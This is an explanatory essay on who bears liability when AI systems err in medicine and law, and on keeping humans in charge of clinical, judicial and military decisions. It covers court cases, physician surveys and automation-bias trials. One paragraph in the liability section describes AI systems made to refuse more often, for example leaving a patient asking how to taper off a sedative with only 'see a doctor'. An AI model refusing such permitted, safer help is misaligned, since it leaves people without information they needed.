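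Strict liability for defects also does not cover every error. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a developer openly states that its system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a court may decide that nobody was entitled to expect better. The ten patients in the earlier example could then go uncompensated in Europe too. They might still have a claim for breach of contract or negligence under national law, since the directive leaves such claims in place. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it.

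Courts in the United States are still working out whether software is a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. The company argued that strict product liability does not apply to its chatbot because software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, allowing the claim to proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

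### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organization responsible for harmful errors.

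The AMA bases its view on mistakes that a doctor cannot see. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what information it used. Legal and medical experts also worry that triage software could misjudge how sick a patient is without the attending doctor knowing.

The policy followed an October issue brief. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives doctors, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses. In such a clause, a hospital may promise to cover claims against the vendor, so the hospital can end up paying even if the law holds the vendor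 liable to the patient.

Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods of evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That position concerns regulation and does not address who should compensate an injured patient. Among developers, HeartWise told the Alabama court that doctors use their own judgment to interpret its results, while Doctronic accepts that its AI should meet a doctor's standard.

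In January the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected to Utah's pilot and told Nolan that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". Ten months later, however, the association asked for protection from liability for some of those decisions. The two positions are compatible if doctors answer for their own judgment and developers for faults that doctors could not have found. But a court would have to separate the doctor's judgment from the developer's fault in each case, and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation has usually exercised some judgment too.

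How much this rule protects doctors depends largely on the words "as intended". In the United States, decision software can avoid regulation as a medical device if doctors are able to review the basis for its recommendations. Developers therefore have a reason to write in the instructions that doctors must review each recommendation. A doctor who accepts one without reviewing it has not used the product as intended and could lose the protection. Doctors might then be unprotected in most of the cases where they need it, since they are most likely to need protection when they relied on the software.

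Shielding doctors completely from liability would go too far. If an AI recommends penicillin for a patient whose chart lists a penicillin allergy, the doctor can prevent the harm in seconds by checking the chart, and liability should give them a reason to look. The AMA is more persuasive about compulsory use, because a hospital that orders its doctors to use a triage tool and sets how many patients each sees in an hour controls both the choice of software and the time available to check it.

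Refusing to use AI may not protect doctors from lawsuits either. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says the standard of care may come to include using it. A 1932 ruling, also by Judge Hand, is a precedent for this. He held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

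### How mock jurors assign blame

Juries can decide American malpractice claims, and jurors may blame a doctor more or less than Hand's formula implies. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' judgment in a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They had 1,334 American adults each read about a radiologist being sued for missing something on a scan. The missed finding was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for 682, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

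Bernstein and colleagues found that 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed, and 50.0 percent did when the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent. But according to 2 Minute Medicine, participants were as likely to side with a radiologist who had used no AI as with one whose AI had made the same mistake, so the AI's agreement gave the radiologist no protection.

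Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they learned the AI's error rates. In the bleed case, the share who did so fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent among those told that half of the AI's alarms were false (a *false discovery rate* of 50 percent). This reaction is sensible, because a radiologist who dismisses an alarm from such a system will be right half the time. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third among participants who learned its *false omission rate*, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as concluding that these figures made jurors "more radiologist friendly".

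If real juries react the same way, fear of lawsuits will push radiologists to go along with the AI's alarms. They would catch more bleeds, but with a false discovery rate of 50 percent, half of the extra scans and treatments would be unnecessary. They would also be less useful as a check on the AI, because disagreeing with it carries a legal risk that agreeing does not.

A later study by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined whether it matters if a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. Its 282 participants considered a case described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). A radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan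 only after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it. According to Penn State, participants were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once.

The injury was the same in both versions, and the radiologist who read the scan twice had missed the bleed twice. Participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for the extra effort. Bernstein told AJMC that reading everything twice takes longer but reduces legal liability, and that each practice has to weigh the two. The extra reading benefits patients only if it prevents missed bleeds, which a mock-jury study cannot measure.

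Neither experiment reproduces a trial, where each side calls experts and lawyers argue for days over what an error rate means. The differences between the versions are more informative than the absolute percentages, because readers were randomly assigned to a version.

### The moral crumple zone

Doctors fear becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of an Air France flight over the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to take over a plane whose behavior they did not understand. Much of the public blame fell on them.

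The AMA's triage example fits this description. If software moves a patient down the queue and the attending doctor never learns of it, the doctor has no chance to prevent the harm. A doctor named as the prescriber on renewals that an AI issues alone also fits the description.

Other cases only look like crumple zones. The doctors at Sampson's clinic relied on a HeartWise report, but they could have looked at the ultrasound images or referred Sampson to a cardiologist because of his family history. To distinguish such cases from real crumple zones, a court could ask whether the doctor had the information, time and authority to change the outcome. A radiologist with ten minutes for a scan has all three. One who must read 40 scans an hour may lack the time, and then whoever set the schedule shares the blame.

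The mock-jury results lie somewhere in between. The radiologist read the scan and missed the bleed, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when they did not know that half of the AI's alarms were false. The developer is best placed to know that figure, so the disclosure the AMA demands would help doctors defend themselves even if legislators rejected the liability shield.

### Legal advice

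For legal work, the cheapest way to prevent an error depends on the kind of error. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends $10 of time on a two-minute search for a cited case, or $300 for a brief with thirty citations. A supplier can program its research tool to run the same searches for far less, which is an argument for making suppliers pay when their tools invent cases. But only the lawyer knows what the client said in a meeting, so mistakes about the facts should remain the lawyer's responsibility.

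The costs of errors in an AI-generated brief currently fall mainly on the person who files it. Courts sanction that person, and a client who loses money will usually sue the lawyer. The lawyer can try to recover the money from the AI supplier, but the supplier wrote the contract between them. People who represent themselves have no lawyer to sue and no lawyer's insurance to draw on.

Europe's new directive will do little to change this. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, which is what most bad legal advice causes. The directive's recitals also state that information is not a product. A supplier could therefore argue that a wrong paragraph about housing law is information, while a claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

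Omissions are especially hard to deter through lawsuits. An American client who sues a lawyer over a lost case usually has to prove that they would have won without the mistake. The tenant whose brief omitted a ruling that an email counts as written notice could not prove this, because the ruling favored the landlord and a complete brief would probably have lost too. The tenant might have spent months on pointless litigation because of the omission, but the damages would be small, so neither the lawyer nor the supplier would have much reason to prevent similar omissions.

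A company that follows bad strategic advice has an even weaker claim. It made the decision itself, its loss is financial, and nobody can show how the alternative would have turned out. Directors owe duties to the company, but those duties do not bind the AI's supplier.

### Harms that nobody can trace to one output

Lawsuits work best when one identifiable mistake injures one identifiable person. Some AI systems will instead make a bad outcome slightly more common among many people. For example, suppose triage software ranks 10,000 emergency patients, and 130 of them are harmed by waiting too long, compared with 100 if the software hadn't been used. The software has harmed 30 people, but nobody can tell which 30. For each of the 130, the chance that the software was responsible is about 23 percent. Courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the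 harm, so all 130 lose and the developer pays nothing.

If the software had raised the number to 250, the chance would be 150/250, or 60 percent. All 250 patients could then win, including the 100 who would have suffered the same harm anyway.

*Proportional liability* avoids both results by having the developer pay each patient according to the probability that it caused the harm. At 23 percent of the loss for each of 130 patients, the developer would pay the equivalent of 30 full claims, which matches the harm it caused. Courts have occasionally accepted similar reasoning. In 1980 California's highest court heard a case about women with cancer whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not identify which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers according to market share. To apply proportional liability to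 triage software, a court would need to know how many patients would have come to harm without it, which someone would have to measure before the hospital started using it.

Several companies may also have contributed to one mistake. For example, a developer might have trained the language model, a second company built a medical product on it, and a hospital connected the product to incomplete records. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. But he added that accountability depends on how responsibility is shared among the builders, how to prove fault inside an opaque model, and what to do about damage that surfaces only after deployment. Courts can make each company liable for the full damages and let the companies divide the bill among themselves.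 This helps the patient, but it gives the small companies a reason to rely on the richest one to pay.

Liability can make some harms more common. A patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice has a possible claim and a transcript to support it. A patient who asks how to taper off a sedative, is told only to see a doctor, and later has a seizure will find it much harder to sue. A company that pays for bad answers but not for refusals will save money by making its system refuse more often, including when an answer would have been safer.

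## The view that people must keep the decision however accurate the machine

Some people argue that a person must make the decision however accurate the machine is. They say that someone has to weigh the values at stake, accept the risk and answer for the result, and that a machine cannot do this. They would still want a doctor to decide on treatment even if no doctor had ever found a mistake in an AI system's choices. Anyone who wants a doctor's signature because reviewers catch errors would have little reason to ask for one in that case.

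Evidence that reviewers miss most errors therefore does not refute this view. It does affect how many wrong decisions to expect when people keep the decision, because they can also overrule correct recommendations.

### Choosing which risks a patient should take

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make this argument for medicine in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. But they think treatment often has no single correct answer, because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Many patients have several diseases, or want outcomes other than those measured in trials. Doctors often have good reason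 to depart from the technically correct answer for these patients, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

For example, an 84-year-old woman might refuse a blood pressure drug that makes her dizzy, because she cares more about walking to her daughter's house than about lowering her risk of a stroke. An AI system could estimate both risks perfectly without settling which matters more to her.

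Parsons and Rodman conclude that the doctor's lasting role is accountability. They argue that a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly. But they say this accountability is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome.

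The point about values supports letting the patient decide more than it supports letting the doctor decide, since an AI system could also ask the woman what she cares about. The case for the doctor depends more on the doctor having something to lose, which can distort decisions as well as improve them. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that protects the doctor more than the patient. Whether doctors choose better because of what they could lose is an empirical question. Even if they don't, the woman's family can ask her doctor to explain a bad outcome, and the doctor can face consequences for it.

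### Judges and the use of force

Williams reports that the New York court system's advisory committee on AI similarly lets judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and recommends that they independently check AI output before relying on it. This rule can be defended without assuming that judges are more accurate than AI. A law professor who would decide a case better than the judge still has no authority to decide it, and a more accurate machine would have none either.

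In practice, drafting and judging are hard to separate. A judge writing an opinion sometimes finds that the reasons do not support the intended ruling. If an AI tool can write a fluent opinion for either side, the judge may never discover the problem. In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60 percent of 112 federal judges already used at least one AI tool, and 30 percent used AI for legal research. New York's interim policy describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing by judges and court staff.

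Pope Leo XIV applied the principle more widely when he spoke to AI scientists and other experts on October 30, 2026. He called for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" whenever a decision concerns someone's life or liberty or involves force, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He warned that placing someone on a target list or in a border control database can reduce them to a data point. He also opposed legal personhood for AI because it could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity". He encouraged states to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*.

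Governments have accepted the principle for nuclear weapons but have avoided binding themselves to it. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom have made a broader statement covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) took note of both statements and demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against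 it.

In May 2026, many countries wanted the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to endorse human control. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia called the reference unnecessary and that later drafts omitted it. The conference still ended without an agreed document.

The most recent agreement is vaguer. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who confirms a target two seconds after it appears on a screen would count as involved. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology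 Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

### What prescribers would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what doctors want. It surveyed 136 American clinicians with authority to prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Of the 136, 86 percent used AI in their jobs.

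The survey asked respondents whether they supported AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5 percent for patients without complex medical problems and 14 percent for those with them. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, it was 5 percent or less.

The gap between low-risk refills and low-risk new prescriptions fits Parsons and Rodman's argument. The drugs are equally risky in both cases, but with a refill somebody has already chosen the treatment. Still, most respondents opposed even the refills, and their comments suggest several reasons. Some doubted that AI was good enough, and many feared being blamed for its mistakes. One pointed out that refill requests help clinicians track when a patient is due for a visit. Clinicians who object only because today's systems make mistakes might change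 their minds once those systems improve, so the survey doesn't show how many think people must decide regardless of accuracy.

LaRocco and colleagues then asked about a safeguard they call *calibrated escalation*, in which the system stops and refers a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 answers given with 95 percent confidence are correct. About two thirds of respondents (67.4 percent) would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard.

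Respondents also rated two systems that refer cases against one that never does, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. The calibrated system scored 3.71 on average and the uncalibrated one 2.06. Respondents apparently considered unreliable referrals more dangerous than none, perhaps because clinicians would assume that any case the system didn't refer was safe.

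The reason for the system's uncertainty matters too. Its training data may include too few similar patients, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty. In other cases, the evidence supports two treatments about equally, so even a perfectly informed doctor could not say which is better. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. About 60 percent of respondents said the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches.

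When the case was ambiguous, 71.0 percent of respondents wanted the system to show the competing options and 15.3 percent wanted it to make no recommendation. When the system lacked experience with such patients, 46.9 percent wanted no recommendation, but 36.9 percent still wanted the options. LaRocco and colleagues favor withholding the recommendation in that case, because a clinician might follow it even though it has no sound basis.

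Finally, respondents read four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had newly prescribed. They rated the responsibility of the developer, regulator, health system, clinician and patient from 0 to 5. In all four cases, the average rating was higher for the three organizations than for the clinician and patient. But the patient, who had consented to the AI, always received the lowest rating, which lowered the average for the clinician and patient. The result therefore does not show that respondents held clinicians less responsible than organizations, and the caption to the paper's chart makes an exception for cases that the AI had referred to a clinician.

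In those referred cases, where the clinician had agreed with the AI, respondents gave the clinician slightly less responsibility, by 0.16 points, if the AI had been confident. LaRocco and colleagues interpret this to mean that clinicians accept more responsibility when they knowingly make a judgment under uncertainty. It could also mean that clinicians can use the AI's confidence as an excuse, which would worry anyone who wants them to take responsibility for the decision.

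Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that people with negative opinions were more likely to answer, so the percentages do not reliably represent American clinicians.

### How much autonomy the safety conditions leave

LaRocco and colleagues set three minimum conditions for AI that prescribes alone. The system must refer cases when its calibrated confidence is low, show the clinician which kind of uncertainty is involved, and record the reasoning behind each decision. They claim that a system that meets these conditions lacks much of what "autonomy" usually means, because it resembles closely supervised decision support.

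How much of the decision-making people keep depends on how many cases the system refers to them. In Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah, the AI referred 28 percent of patients to a doctor. At that rate, a system handling 100,000 renewals would send 28,000 to doctors and issue the other 72,000 by itself.

If the system issues a renewal only when it is at least 99 percent confident, and its confidence is well calibrated, up to 720 of the 72,000 could still be wrong. No doctor would see those errors beforehand, though the records would help someone investigate afterwards. A stricter threshold would leave fewer errors and send more patients to doctors, and at some point the claim would become true.

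The conditions do stop the system from setting its own limits, provided someone other than its developer sets the threshold. Whoever sets it will decide how much autonomy remains. Only 5.3 percent of respondents would give that decision to AI companies, but no other single candidate won a majority.

### When a signature is only a formality

Critics reply that keeping a person in charge often means little in practice. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Such policies can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. Both would then go to public review.

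Doctors have made similar complaints. An opinion piece, KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), argues that clicking "sign" is not the same as authorship. BMJ Future Health (2026) gives the example of a specialist who sees a cyst on a thyroid scan as harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary treatment. Overruling it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool was right. The specialist formally makes the decision but has strong reasons to defer to the tool, and may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control.

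Part of Green's criticism does not apply to this view, because owning a decision requires less expertise than finding errors in the advice. A patient who understands what surgery and radiation involve can choose between them without being able to check the survival figures. But someone who does not understand the options, or has no time to consider them, is not choosing. Parsons and Rodman seem to agree, since they say that a clinician must reason about a decision to own it.

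Meeting that condition limits how many decisions people can keep. Suppose a doctor has five hours a week to approve 600 renewals, or 30 seconds for each. If the AI issued 540 routine renewals alone, the doctor would have five minutes for each of the other 60. A rule that the doctor must approve all 600 would leave little time to think about any of them.

### What it costs to withhold a more accurate system

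A harder objection is that people will die if a less accurate person decides. Medical Economics reports comparisons in which some AI systems found the right diagnosis in written cases more often than physicians did. Suppose doctors order a dangerous dose for 500 of 10,000 patients and an AI system would do so for 300. If one dangerous dose in 20 is fatal, ten more patients die when doctors decide without the AI than when the AI decides. Someone who defends leaving the decision to doctors has to justify those deaths, and it would be difficult to tell the families that accountability was the reason.

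The usual reply is that doctors can keep the decision and still use the AI's advice. Doctors who followed good advice most of the time would save most of the ten. This works for a dose, which a doctor can confirm in seconds, but less well where waiting for a person is dangerous or no one is available.

Law has a severe shortage of advisers. Williams notes that an AI model is often the only help available to people who represent themselves. Forbidding a tenant to take legal advice from a chatbot would often leave her with none. Legal aid professionals are also turning to AI. In a 2024 survey in Illinois, 90 percent of them reported little or no use of it, but a year later 74 percent reported using it.

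The principle that people must decide does not require such a ban, because the tenant herself decides what to file. She has more at stake than any lawyer would, since she bears the consequences. She would be left without help only if a licensed professional had to make the decision. Anyone who argues for that requirement needs evidence that professionals improve the result, or at least that enough of them are available.

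Some doctors would let AI make some decisions on its own. Guidance from the American College of Physicians, as summarized by epocrates, says this should be rare and limited to simple, low-risk decisions, with a clinician always available to step in. It also treats the loss of doctors' skills as an ethical problem, because a clinician who has stopped practicing a skill may no longer notice the AI's mistakes.

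### Separating the facts from the goal

Another way to reduce this drawback is to let the AI establish the facts and let people choose the goal. Parsons and Rodman expect a similar division in medicine, with AI doing more of the diagnosis while doctors and patients choose the treatment.

Suppose a blood thinner would lower a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 3 to 1 percent, but raise the risk of serious bleeding from 1 to 4 percent. If the patient considers a stroke *k* times as bad as a serious bleed, the drug is worth taking when

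*k* × 2 > 3,

or when *k* is more than 1.5. An AI system may estimate the four risks better than any doctor. But *k* is the patient's to choose, so someone who considers a stroke three times as bad should take the drug, and someone who considers the two equally bad should not. More accurate risk estimates would not change who gets to choose *k*.

A judge could likewise use an AI estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and decide how high a risk justifies prison. A company's owners could ask for the odds of bankruptcy under two plans, and decide how much risk to take for faster growth. This approach is weakest for strategy, because an executive can't check whether the odds are any good, and many companies work out what they want only while comparing plans.

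This division of labor also allows AI to act on its own in some cases. Once a patient and doctor have chosen a treatment, a routine prescription renewal mostly carries out their choice, so a system could issue it without taking over the decision about goals. It would have to stop issuing renewals if something relevant changed, such as a pregnancy or a new side effect.

The main difficulty is that a person can choose only from the options the AI presents, and must rely on the facts it reports. If the system lists two treatments and leaves out a third, it has already made part of the choice. It can also influence the patient by reporting the risk of death but not the risk of spending a year in a wheelchair. In law, research is even harder to separate from decision. If no court has decided whether an email counts as notice "in writing", deciding that is the judge's job, even though it may look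 like a question for research.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. If an AI warning system reports that missiles will almost certainly land in ten minutes, the president still decides whether to launch, so the American and Chinese promise is kept. The British and French statement also covers the actions that inform the decision, so it would require people to control the warning as well.

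## Whether experts catch wrong AI advice

The case for having the signing professional check every output depends on that person catching most errors, because a signature otherwise offers little protection. Phased testing, as in Utah's prescription pilots, also depends on doctors catching most errors, because the pilots use their judgments to measure the AI. Liability depends partly on how many errors experts catch, since this helps determine whether a check was worth the effort. The view that people must keep the decision regardless of accuracy does not depend on how many errors they catch.

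### A trial with deliberate errors

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether physicians catch wrong AI advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the original recommendations and 22 to receive a version with errors inserted into three of the six.

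Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

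These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the three altered cases. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so this figure is not exactly the rate at which physicians caught the errors. Some of the right answers may have come from physicians who never saw the flawed advice.

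The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may reflect correct advice helping the control group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, and correct ones greatly improved accuracy.

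### The comparison with a colleague

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from a colleague does similar harm and that uniform skepticism is the wrong remedy. Doctors constantly act on information from other people, such as a radiologist's report or a referral letter, and few would recheck all of it.

If an AI system is right in 95 of 100 cases, a doctor who distrusts every recommendation equally spends 95 percent of the effort checking correct advice, and will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The doctor needs a way to tell which five recommendations to distrust.

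The trial's averages are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers made half of the recommendations wrong, an error rate no hospital would tolerate. By the estimate above, each wrong recommendation lowered the chance of a right first choice by about 29 percentage points. A system that was wrong in 5 percent of cases would therefore lead to between one and two fewer right diagnoses per 100 patients than a system that was never wrong.

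A colleague may sound hesitant when unsure, but an LLM may write just as fluently when it is wrong. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues are careful, whereas an LLM's supplier can replace it with a new version before anyone has learned its weaknesses.

### Planted and natural errors

Other experiments with planted errors have found lower catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

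Errors that researchers plant in a study may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. They usually appear far more often than errors do in practice, so a participant who notices one may become suspicious of the rest. A doctor at work might see fifty good recommendations in a row and stop checking before a bad one appears. Natural errors also tend to occur in difficult cases, where the doctor is more likely to be wrong too. But a researcher can design a planted error to be as convincing as possible, and a participant diagnosing a fictitious patient has less reason to be careful.

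In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, some a ranked list of five, and some one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in place. A control group had no AI.

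When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25 to 31 percent of assessments. When it listed five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they gave that first diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent. The list may have been more persuasive because it resembles how doctors normally reason, but each figure is based on only a handful of cases. Many radiologists who rejected GPT-4's wrong answer could have given another wrong one, so the share who reached the right diagnosis may be lower than the share who rejected the error.

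Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of the control group. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often (30 percent) as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, so most of the benefit probably came from something else, such as greater willingness to accept correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues, however, conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

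Clinicians treating real patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya could ask GPT-4o for feedback on their notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The physicians judged 115 of the AI's responses potentially harmful. The clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

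Clinicians made no AI-induced changes in 62 percent of all consultations, so in many of those 48 cases they may have ignored the tool rather than noticed its error. The 48 cases therefore don't show that clinicians caught 42 percent of the errors. The 67 adopted cases are also hard to interpret. About a third of the harmful responses were harmful because the AI left out a critical diagnosis, and a clinician could "adopt" that omission by leaving the notes unchanged.

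### Attempts to make review work better

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tried to reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a guide to how much to trust it in general. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three LLMs from different model families.

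The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely explanation, because the physicians could not use a general accuracy figure to identify which three recommendations were wrong.

The traffic light may work less well on mistakes ChatGPT makes itself than on correct recommendations that a researcher has changed into wrong ones. Another LLM has a good chance of producing the original answer to an altered case, but a case that ChatGPT gets wrong is probably hard for LLMs in general, so the other three may give the wrong answer a green light.

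In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether physicians check more carefully when told who is responsible. The 96 licensed physicians in their analysis each diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, the physicians recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

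The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. Three groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw reminders of it during the task. The first group's statement gave the physician full responsibility, and the second group's split it equally. For the third group, in a condition Liu and Wu call *dynamic responsibility*, reminders appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The fourth group was a control.

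| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that a duty to verify makes professionals more careful, although no participant risked a lawsuit or losing a license. Equal responsibility left physicians far too sure or unsure of their answers, and may have reduced accuracy (*P* = 0.07). Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group.

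The dynamic and equal groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates but ended 22 points apart, which suggests that the reminders affected which diagnoses physicians changed. The outcomes do not separate cases where GPT-5.2 was wrong from cases where it was right, so physicians may have caught more of its errors, accepted more of its correct advice, or both. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the result needs repeating. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors who see such reminders every day might learn to ignore them.

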